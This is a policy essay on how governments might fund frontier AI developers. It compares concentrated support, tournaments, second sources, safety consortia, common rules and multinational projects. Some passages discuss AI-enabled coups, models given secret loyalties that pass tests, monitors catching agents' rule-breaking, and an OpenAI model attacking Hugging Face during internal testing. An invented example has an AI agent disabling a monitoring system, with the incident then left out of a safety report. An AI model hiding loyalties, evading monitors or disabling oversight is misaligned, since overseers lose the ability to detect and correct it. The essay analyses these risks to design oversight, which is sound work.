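In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Managers who don't fear losing customers can avoid unpleasant decisions, such as replacing a colleague or admitting that a product needs redesigning. A soft budget constraint also removes the fear of running out of money.

A secure firm may also gain less from improving its product, as Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962. If a monopolist earns $10 billion a year and could earn $12 billion with a better product, the improvement adds only $2 billion a year to its earnings. A newcomer that captured the market with the same product would gain the whole $12 billion.

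Iron ore is one of the clearest cases. For decades, mines around the Great Lakes had almost no competition in supplying the region's steelworks. When Brazilian ore began to threaten their business in the early 1980s, the mines roughly doubled their output per worker within a few years. James Schmitz traced most of the gain to changes in working practices, which the mines could have made much earlier.

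A firm that is secure from competition can also invest in long-term research. Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947, belonged to the company that ran most of America's telephone system. Someone who favors concentrating state support might add that safety requires the same security, since a frontier developer without close rivals would have less reason to rush. That is a fair point about speed, but managers who have stopped worrying about rivals may also relax about tedious safety work, particularly when its failures are rare and hard for outsiders to see.

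### The fighter engine competition

The US Air Force's purchases of fighter engines let it compare having one supplier with having two. In the 1970s it bought the engines for both of its new fighters, the F-15 and the F-16, from Pratt & Whitney. The engine, the F100, was powerful for its weight, but it stalled in flight and its parts wore out too quickly. Stalls were especially dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine. Air Force officials complained that Pratt & Whitney was slow to fix the faults and expected the government to pay.

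In 1979 the Air Force began paying General Electric to adapt an engine it had developed for the B-1 bomber. In 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 of its next 160 engines from General Electric and the remaining 40 from Pratt & Whitney. It then divided the orders year by year, so each company knew it would lose orders if its engine was poor or its price was high.

In 2007 GAO told Congress what an Air Force assessment had found about the first four years of competition.

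| Cost | Saving, according to the Air Force |
|---|---|
| Buying the engines | About 30% |
| Running and repairing them | About 16% |
| Both together | About 21% |

GAO also reported that reliability improved and contractors responded faster. Pratt & Whitney produced an improved F100 with digital controls and longer-lasting parts, and both companies offered warranties.

The size of the savings is uncertain because the Air Force had to compare the prices it paid with its estimate of what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a competitor. Pratt & Whitney had also begun many of its repairs before it lost any orders. General Electric's early work may have encouraged these repairs, but some would have happened anyway. The second engine was also unusually cheap to develop because the bomber programme had already paid for much of the work.

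In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a second engine for a newer fighter, the F-35, over the objections of many in Congress. GAO had estimated that competition would need to save 10% to 12% to repay the remaining investment, and the Pentagon doubted that it would save that much.

An AI equivalent would be much cheaper for the United States. Private investors already fund several frontier developers, so the government can keep a second source by giving it some orders. Korea would have to finance a second frontier developer largely with public money, so its choice would be more like the one over the F-35.

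### Does safety work slacken without rivals?

Competition made the fighter engines more reliable partly because the Air Force could count the failures. The most severe AI accidents may not have happened yet, so a buyer can't reward the developer that has fewer of them. Rival developers can still help because the state can compare them with each other.

Andrei Shleifer showed in 1985 that a regulator can control a monopoly's costs by setting its price according to the costs of similar firms elsewhere. The same idea can apply to safety. An overseer can't tell whether a developer is doing well if all it knows is that the developer's monitoring system catches 70% of its agents' attempts to break the rules. If another developer catches 90% on a comparable test, the overseer can ask the first why it catches fewer. Rivals also prompt each other to investigate, as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging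 Face attack prompted Anthropic to do.

The people running a public programme can be careless or rushed even when it has no rivals. For two decades NASA's space shuttle was the only American vehicle that carried astronauts. Insulating foam had hit the shuttles on many flights, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 foam knocked a hole in Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven people. The investigators blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam. They also described pressure to keep to the timetable for building a space station.

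American nuclear power stations offer a more hopeful example. After Three Mile Island, their owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows chief executives how theirs rate against others. Most of the owners were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, yet their plants' safety records improved greatly over the next twenty years. Stricter public regulation probably contributed. The institute could compare owners because there were dozens of them, but an exclusive AI project would have no domestic peers.

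A developer can keep working on safety without commercial competition, but its efforts are harder to judge when no other organisation is doing similar work. If a state concentrates its support in one developer, overseers can still compare that developer with its rivals as long as the rivals remain near the frontier. But if the developer's most important work is secret, overseers may be comparing only the less dangerous part.

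### What one project would do to political power

The political effects could be more serious than those on prices or effort. In a research note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give three reasons why an exclusive Western project would concentrate power.

- It would remove the rivals that could expose abuse, and would itself have more resources than any of them had.
- It would narrow access. Companies that compete have a strong incentive to sell good models widely and cheaply, while a sole project could keep its best ones for itself. Everyone else would then be weaker in comparison.
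- It would tie the developer to the government. There is only one president, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will work with the White House. The project would gain some of the state's other powers, and neither could easily restrain the other.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. An exclusive project could train models and let many companies adapt and sell them, and the law could bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such limits would last. A company with competitors has to sell access to survive, whereas an exclusive project would do so only because a policy required it, and a powerful enough project might ignore the policy.

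Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose centralising. They expect an exclusive project to do little to reduce the risk that AI itself takes over, and they think the danger of a permanent dictatorship outweighs that small benefit.

Readers can accept this reasoning but reach a different answer. Hadshar and Davidson both put the probability of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept more concentrated power for even a modest improvement in safety. Forethought also concedes that it might be impossible to secure several projects against theft, and that regulation might fail to slow them. It expects good management to matter more than the number of projects.

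### How AI could help a small group seize power

In a 2025 report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe how that concentration could lead to an AI-enabled coup. People who seize a state have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

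The report describes three dangers. First, a head of state or a company's chief executive could have AI systems built to obey them personally. Second, someone could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served that person when it mattered. The model might also pass this loyalty on to models it helped build. Third, a small group could have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at military planning, hacking or persuasion.

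Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument assumes AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on. But the warning applies even to a careful developer, because a company that is excellent at keeping its models under control could still be dangerous if the person in control wanted to misuse them.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much rivals could help against secret loyalties. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone at a given project plants a secret loyalty in its model, and each team that examines the model has an independent 50% chance of finding it.

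| Arrangement | Teams that examine each model | Chance that a secret loyalty escapes notice somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 1 | 1.0% |
| Three projects that examine one another's models | 3 | 0.7% |
| Three projects that examine only their own | 1 | 3.0% |

More projects mean more places where someone could plant a hidden loyalty in a model, so rivals lower the risk in this example only if they can test each other's models. But a model with such a loyalty at one of three projects would still face two capable competitors, unlike a model at an exclusive project.

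Concentrated support leaves rival developers in business but can shut them out of the most sensitive work. If only one developer builds models for the armed forces and trains them on classified data, no competitor will be able to examine those models. The state would then rely on a single developer for the work in which a hidden loyalty would do the most damage.

### Is private power any more accountable?

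Competition among several AI companies does not give voters control over them. Voters did not choose the people who run OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a few firms could collude or want the same things from a government. Baig and Annett, the economists who compared AI with nuclear technology, make this part of their case for public ownership. In Khanna's summary, they argue that economic concentration turns into political power and that public ownership would weaken that link. They also argue that the public deserves a share of the returns because publicly funded research and everyone's data made AI possible. In the DBS podcast *Kopi Time E178*, where they discuss the reaction to their proposal, they give AI's strategic importance as another reason for public ownership.

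In June 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in each of the largest American AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The companies would hand over shares rather than cash. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares' votes to block harmful decisions (Newsday, 2026). The government would also get equal representation on each company's board.

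Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend government stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with so much control over the companies would also have reasons to keep them from ever failing.

Because the fund would own half of every large developer, the government would have little reason to favour one of them. In the earlier example, the $3 billion that one developer lost through a delay would mostly go to its rivals, which the government would also half own. But if a safety rule slowed the whole industry and cut the companies' value by 5%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $350 billion, so the government would be tempted to regulate them all leniently.

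In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders (2026) support public ownership only if private ownership fails. They would turn the two companies' research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility. Congress would supervise the research, and staff would earn civil service pay. They accept that some of the best staff would presumably leave for the remaining private developers. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, Schneier and Sanders favour the kind of intervention for companies that stay private that makes airlines and drug makers balance profit with safety.

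Ackerman proposes a more drastic version, in which the state would take the companies without compensation. He treats the matter as one of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act, which others have proposed using for an exclusive project.

*Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) argues that moving an American company's data centres to Canada would not free Canadians from American influence, because OpenAI coordinates its programme for other countries with the US government. It also rejects reliance on Canadian companies, because they too exist to make a profit. That objection applies to a private national champion as well as a foreign supplier. A state that supports such a champion pays much of what a public developer would cost but leaves the decisions to the firm's shareholders.

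These writers are right that private developers hold power without much public control. Whether public ownership would improve this depends on who controls the owner. A president who nominated the commission's members would have some influence over every large AI company in the country, including those that might otherwise expose an abuse by his own government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can react when a developer refuses its terms, and under public ownership the developer might never refuse.

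### How much changes if the rivals survive?

Concentrated support produces some of these dangers in full and others only weakly.

| Effect | Concentrated support | Exclusive project |
|---|---|---|
| The state has its own reasons to protect the developer | Yes | Yes, and more strongly |
| Officials depend on the developer for information | Partly, since rivals can contradict it | Almost entirely |
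| The developer can afford to slacken | On public work, though private customers can leave | Yes, unless foreign rivals keep it alert |
| Outsiders can't detect abuse | Mainly in classified work | In nearly all frontier work |
| The public loses access to the best models | Unlikely | Likely, unless the law requires access |
| One organisation holds decisive political power | Only if it gets far ahead | A serious danger from the start |

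The first row matters most for a government considering only concentrated support, because private competition does not remove the state's conflict of interest. The last three rows depend on whether rivals stay strong, and support for one developer could weaken those rivals even if no law bans their work.

Forethought reasons that a second project can cover its costs if the market's revenue is more than twice the cost of a project. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models and each developer needs $40 billion to stay at the frontier. Two developers with $50 billion each can both survive. If public contracts and official approval bring the favoured one $65 billion, the other is left with $35 billion and must eventually drop out or find investors willing to cover its losses. If it drops out, the country has an exclusive project that no legislature voted for, without the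 safeguards that a deliberately created one might have included.

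## Which forms of support would keep the benefits at less risk?

A government has several other ways to spend the money it might give to a single developer, and they differ most when something goes wrong. It could run a tournament, keep a second source beside its main developer, fund a consortium that does only safety work, or set common rules and support every developer that meets them. It could also favour one developer, but on much stricter terms.

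### One budget and one hidden failure

In this invented example, a state has $10 billion to spend over five years, and its country has three developers. Ash is the most capable and has the best published safety record. Birch is six months behind, with an average record. Cedar is a year behind and often releases models after very little testing. The state prefers Ash. Halfway through the programme, a former engineer shows officials that one of Ash's AI agents switched off a monitoring system the year before. Ash fixed the fault but left the incident out of its safety report.

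Under concentrated support, the state pays Ash $2 billion a year but holds back a fifth of each payment until the programme ends. When the engineer comes forward, Ash has received $4 billion and the state still controls $6 billion. That money gives the state limited leverage because public agencies have built their systems around Ash's models, and moving to Birch would take 18 months and cost $3 billion. Ash knows that officials will stay if they think staying adds only $1 billion of expected harm.

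With a second source, the state gives Ash 70% of the money and Birch 30%. Birch's staff have security clearances and some agencies already use its models, so moving to Birch takes six months and costs $0.5 billion. Leaving Ash is now cheaper than staying. The state could also give Birch the larger share next year, as the US Air Force could with its fighter engines. In return for this freedom, the state spends $3 billion over the five years on a developer it considers second best.

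In the tournament, the state gives each developer $1 billion over the first two years. It then drops Cedar, gives Ash and Birch $2 billion each over the next two years, and keeps $3 billion for the winner. At the halfway point, it can disqualify Ash and continue with Birch. It might bring Cedar back, much as Korea gave a vacant place in its contest to a newcomer. But if the engineer had waited until the fifth year, the state would have had only one developer left, probably Ash.

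The safety consortium spends the money on shared tests, security methods and research. The state hasn't paid for Ash's own models, so it has no payment to cut off. The state could expel Ash, but then the most capable developer in the country would lose access to the best safety methods. The consortium is more useful for getting Birch and Cedar to check their own systems for the same fault. It might struggle to spend $2 billion a year well, since that is ten times SEMATECH's annual budget before adjusting for inflation.

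Under common rules, the state spends $2 billion on a public testing body and shares the other $8 billion equally among the developers that pass. Cedar has not passed, so it has received nothing and can't release its latest models. The state can now end Ash's support, fine it and block its next release. Because the rules are law, the state could fine Ash or block its releases even if Ash had never taken public money.

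| Design | Ash has received | Money left | What the state can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One favoured developer | $4.0 billion | $6.0 billion | Withhold payments and demand repairs | It has no replacement for 18 months |
| Tournament | $1.5 billion | $6.0 billion | Disqualify Ash and continue with Birch | This works only while two developers remain |
| Lead developer and second source | $3.5 billion | $5.0 billion | Move work to Birch within six months | Birch's models are less capable |
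| Safety consortium | Nothing for its own models | $5.0 billion | Get every member to look for the same fault | It has no payments to cut |
| Common rules | $2.0 billion | $5.0 billion | End support, fine Ash and block its next release | It needs a law and skilled inspectors |

### Where each design is weakest

| Design | Racing | Capture | Complacency | Technical lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One favoured developer | Rivals may hurry to keep up | Strong, since officials have one firm to defend | Strong, if the developer expects a rescue | One firm's methods |
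| Tournament | Every review is a deadline | Grows as developers drop out | Low until the last round | Slow-maturing approaches drop out early |
| Lead developer and second source | The two compete for public orders | Weaker, since officials can compare | Low | Two firms' methods, perhaps similar ones |
| Safety consortium | Changes little | Members shape the agenda together | Members may cut their own safety work | Shared tests have shared blind spots |
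| Common rules | Can slow every domestic developer at once | Large developers may shape the rules | Developers may do just enough to pass | Old tests may stay in force |

A tournament's deadlines put pressure on developers to cut testing short, because a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose its place. The state can reduce this pressure by requiring a safety inspection before each round and giving no credit for finishing early. If it buys from two developers, it can shift orders towards the one that inspectors rate higher, so that neither loses its share by delaying for legitimate reasons.

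Of the five designs, only common rules directly restrain developers the state doesn't fund. In Gan's model, slowing all three developers together reduced the danger far more than slowing one. A test before release would achieve less, since developers could still race to train models and use them internally.

Common rules are also open to capture, because the largest developers may welcome tests that only they can afford. But Ash and Birch each gain if inspectors catch the other breaking the rules, so officials hear more than one version of events. The regulator needs the power to change outdated tests without waiting for a new law.

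A state can combine these designs. In the example, it could spend $2 billion on testing, $1 billion on a consortium and $7 billion on contracts with Ash and Birch, both of which have passed. Careful developers would still get steady money and help with security. The state would give up the chance to buy one developer an overwhelming lead, but $10 billion is too little for that anyway, since Anthropic spent almost as much on computing in a single quarter of 2026.

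### How common rules could work

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan based on how the FAA certifies types of aircraft. The plan would apply to any model a developer intends to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects. It also proves that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training can't start until the regulator authorises it.
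2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans experiments to test each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets out how the developer may deploy it and what safety work must continue afterwards.

The second step is the hardest. Nobody has a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, or a reliable experiment to test each one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges both problems. It also warns that computing power may be a poor way to choose which models to check, that the process could slow innovation, and that a developer might use a model internally without permission. Internal use matters because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which checking models only before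 release would not have prevented.

The FAA's record is also less reassuring than the plan suggests. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because both involved foreign airlines, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

A state that isn't ready for certification could begin with the steps Winter and Bullock recommend in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate before deciding how strict to be. Their steps include reporting duties, protection for staff who report dangers, testing before release, and security standards for model weights. They expect these to cost taxpayers money but place almost no burden on developers. Testing capacity would be useful under all five designs, because a state that can't test models can't check whether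 the developer it favours keeps its promises. But the security standards would be voluntary, and a developer like Cedar would probably ignore them.

Competing developers will at least sign the same declaration. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined Canada and several other countries in one on safety and security (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories affirm a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened earlier safety promises, so a declaration can't replace inspections.

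### What a contract with one developer needs

A state that still prefers a single developer has to rely on the contract for much of its protection. Only some of the terms remain enforceable once the state depends on the developer.

| Term | What it should require | Can the state enforce it against a firm it needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged payment | Payment only after each stage passes an audit, with part held back to the end | Yes, because it already has the money |
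| Independent audit | Inspectors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, with constant access to its records | Yes, if access starts on the first day |
| Publication of safety results | Reports on fixed dates, leaving out only agreed secrets | Yes, if the auditor publishes them |
| Separate funder and regulator | One body pays, another regulates, and neither answers to the other | Yes, because the state can do this by law |
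| Security duties | Regular tests of how well the developer protects its weights | Partly, because withholding money doesn't protect the weights |
| Limits on political activity | No lobbying with public money, and disclosure of all political spending | Partly |
| Exit clause | Agreed grounds for leaving, a handover period, and rights to data and software | Only if another supplier is ready |

The state can enforce a term most easily when it can act without the developer's help. For example, it can withhold its money, publish its auditor's findings and separate its own agencies. But if a developer fails to protect its weights, the state may have to send its own experts to repair the damage.

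Limits on political activity are weak for a different reason. American law bars federal contractors from donating to candidates for federal office, though their executives can donate their own money. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government can't use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. A contract could therefore stop Ash from lobbying with public money, but probably not from running political advertisements with its own. The subsidy would also free up some of Ash's own money for those advertisements.

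The contract should specify what the developer has to report and when. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests three triggers for reports from an exclusive project, and they would work just as well in a contract. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Effective computing power counts improvements in methods as well as extra chips. Developers already used this measure to decide when to test again, but their thresholds differed. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one.

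Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the threshold for reporting an ability set well below the threshold for pausing, so that leaders hear about a danger early. Employees who disagree with their managers could stay anonymous while a representative argues their case, and someone would have to settle the dispute. Ash's engineer might have used such a procedure instead of leaving.

Harsh penalties for every failure would encourage developers to hide their failures. Suppose Ash finds the fault when it has received $4 billion and expects $6 billion more. If it reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that the state will end its support, so reporting it would cost Ash $3 billion on average. If it hides the fault, there is a 25% chance that someone will find out and Ash will lose the same $6 billion, so hiding it would cost $1.5 billion on average, half as much as reporting it.

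A better contract would protect a developer that promptly reports and repairs a failure. If that protection cut the chance of losing support to 5%, reporting a failure would cost Ash an average of only $0.3 billion. The contract could also make Ash repay the first $4 billion if it hid a failure, which would raise the average cost of hiding one to $2.5 billion. That cost would rise further if staff brought evidence to the auditor.

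An exit clause needs a practical way to leave as well as agreed grounds for leaving. The clause could let another company run the last approved model for two years while agencies move. The state could test this by moving one agency to a different supplier every year. Software that lets agencies swap models, like the system Britain is buying from Arondite, would make these moves much easier.

### Three plans for several countries

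Several countries could instead support one project together. This might stop any one government from controlling the AI, but the project would still be a single organisation, so many of the problems of concentrated support would remain.

| | Belfield's partnership | Oxford blueprint | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, its allies and leading companies | Mid-sized economies without the United States or China | The United States and eight allies, with others free to join |
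| Ownership | Governments, companies and investors share the cost | Members share costs and rights, on terms still to settle | Shares, of which the United States holds 52% |
| Votes | The US government decides after consulting the others | Left to the founding members | By shares, with two-thirds needed for major decisions |
| Other developers | Gradually lose access to the best chips | Carry on | Members ban frontier training outside the project |
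| Main safety claim | A clear lead and more scrutiny | Less pressure for quick profit | Time to pause |

Haydn Belfield's plan, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, begins with a pilot. The members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one data centre and train one frontier model with careful testing. They would then decide whether to pay for the next stage, and decide again every year or two. If the project went well, chip makers would sell their best chips to it first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. Belfield says this would not ban private developers from frontier training, but the effect would be almost the same for a developer that couldn't buy the chips.

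Belfield uses his own judgment to rank the partnership against private projects and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. He expects allies to demand evidence and discussion, which would make it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision. But he also expects the US government to have the final say. Its allies could restrain it mainly by threatening to leave, and that threat would matter only if they supplied something essential, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines.

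Belfield acknowledges that his plan might reduce about four frontier projects to one, with more bureaucracy and fewer approaches. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets the first and greatest benefit. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies jointly build their own frontier models. They expect national champions to remain behind the frontier, duplicate each other's infrastructure and perhaps need foreign owners. Under their proposal, countries would pool their chips, data and researchers. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though this doesn't show how many would move. Members could contribute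 money, computers or staff, and some licences might depend on how much each contributed. Appointed managers would make quick decisions under the members' oversight.

The blueprint's safety argument is that a public partnership doesn't need to pursue short-term profit, and that its reputation for responsible work would attract researchers whom other developers also want. But a partnership formed to catch up with the leaders would also be under pressure to hurry.

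Money is the biggest obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it $20.6 billion, while warning that these figures are unreliable and don't represent annual budgets. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimated in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that a serious attempt would cost far more, about $500 billion over four years, and need around three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The five large data centres that the EU plans would hold at least 500,000 AI chips in total, about a sixth as many.

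In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that a group of rich democracies could afford this, but doubts that any treasury would agree to it. The project would have no clear customers, and the United States could withhold the chips or the AI agents that now write much of the leading developers' code. Leicht adds that no advocate of the project has worked out how to protect it from both American pressure and voters at home.

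Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an exclusive project. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, so they would still have to judge which developer was safe.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone with its 52%. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the requirement for founders' agreement. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares from the 23% set aside for later investors. If companies bought the full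 23% as non-voting shares and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes (52 out of 77), enough to make major decisions alone. The allies' protection therefore depends on adding the founders' agreement requirement to the treaty.

The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse the shutdown switches.

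The safety argument is that a monopoly would be able to pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. But the project would also bring AGI sooner, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The writer accepts this in return for more control, but has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. Hadshar and Davidson's objection about concentrated power would apply here too.

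The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and COMSAT, a private American company, managed it for the first 15 years. Intelsat is good evidence that countries will share a valuable technology under American leadership, but weaker evidence that they could restrain the United States, because controlling a telephone satellite gave nobody the power that controlling AGI might.

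### Does the state host the leading developers?

The United States can bind most of the leading developers by law, inspect them and buy from several at once. It can also decide who else may use their models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic had given fifteen partner countries access to Mythos less than two weeks earlier. The United States later lifted the order, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

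A country without leading developers can't make foreign models safer by supporting a much weaker developer at home. Such support might make the country less dependent, but there are cheaper ways to do that. As Winter-Levy argues, the best choice depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives.

If cheap models stay close to the best ones, using AI well matters more than building it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that middle powers compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. If the gap widens, a country needs some way to discourage the United States from cutting off its access to the best models. Winter-Levy thinks that controlling an essential part of the AI supply chain helps in almost every case, and helps most when AI poses the greatest risk to middle powers. South Korea, for example, makes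 memory chips that AI data centres need, which may give it more influence over American developers than a model of its own would.

Chatham House, a British think tank, describes another option, in which a country commits to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access. This is cheap, but the June 2026 order suggests that a guarantee might be worth little in a crisis. The country would have a single foreign supplier and no say in how that supplier's government regulated it.

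Countries can also act together without building a frontier model. In October, McLauchlan's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026) reported that Canada is joining Europe's supercomputer programme. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep meaningful control over their technology. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says an alternative to American and Chinese technology is viable only if a group of middle powers agrees on standards for buying AI and pools its purchasing power.

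Those purchasing standards could include safety requirements. A group of countries could test every model before public agencies bought it, and require its developer to report serious incidents and admit inspectors. A developer might give up Canada's orders to avoid an inspection, but it would find it much harder to give up orders from Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU together.
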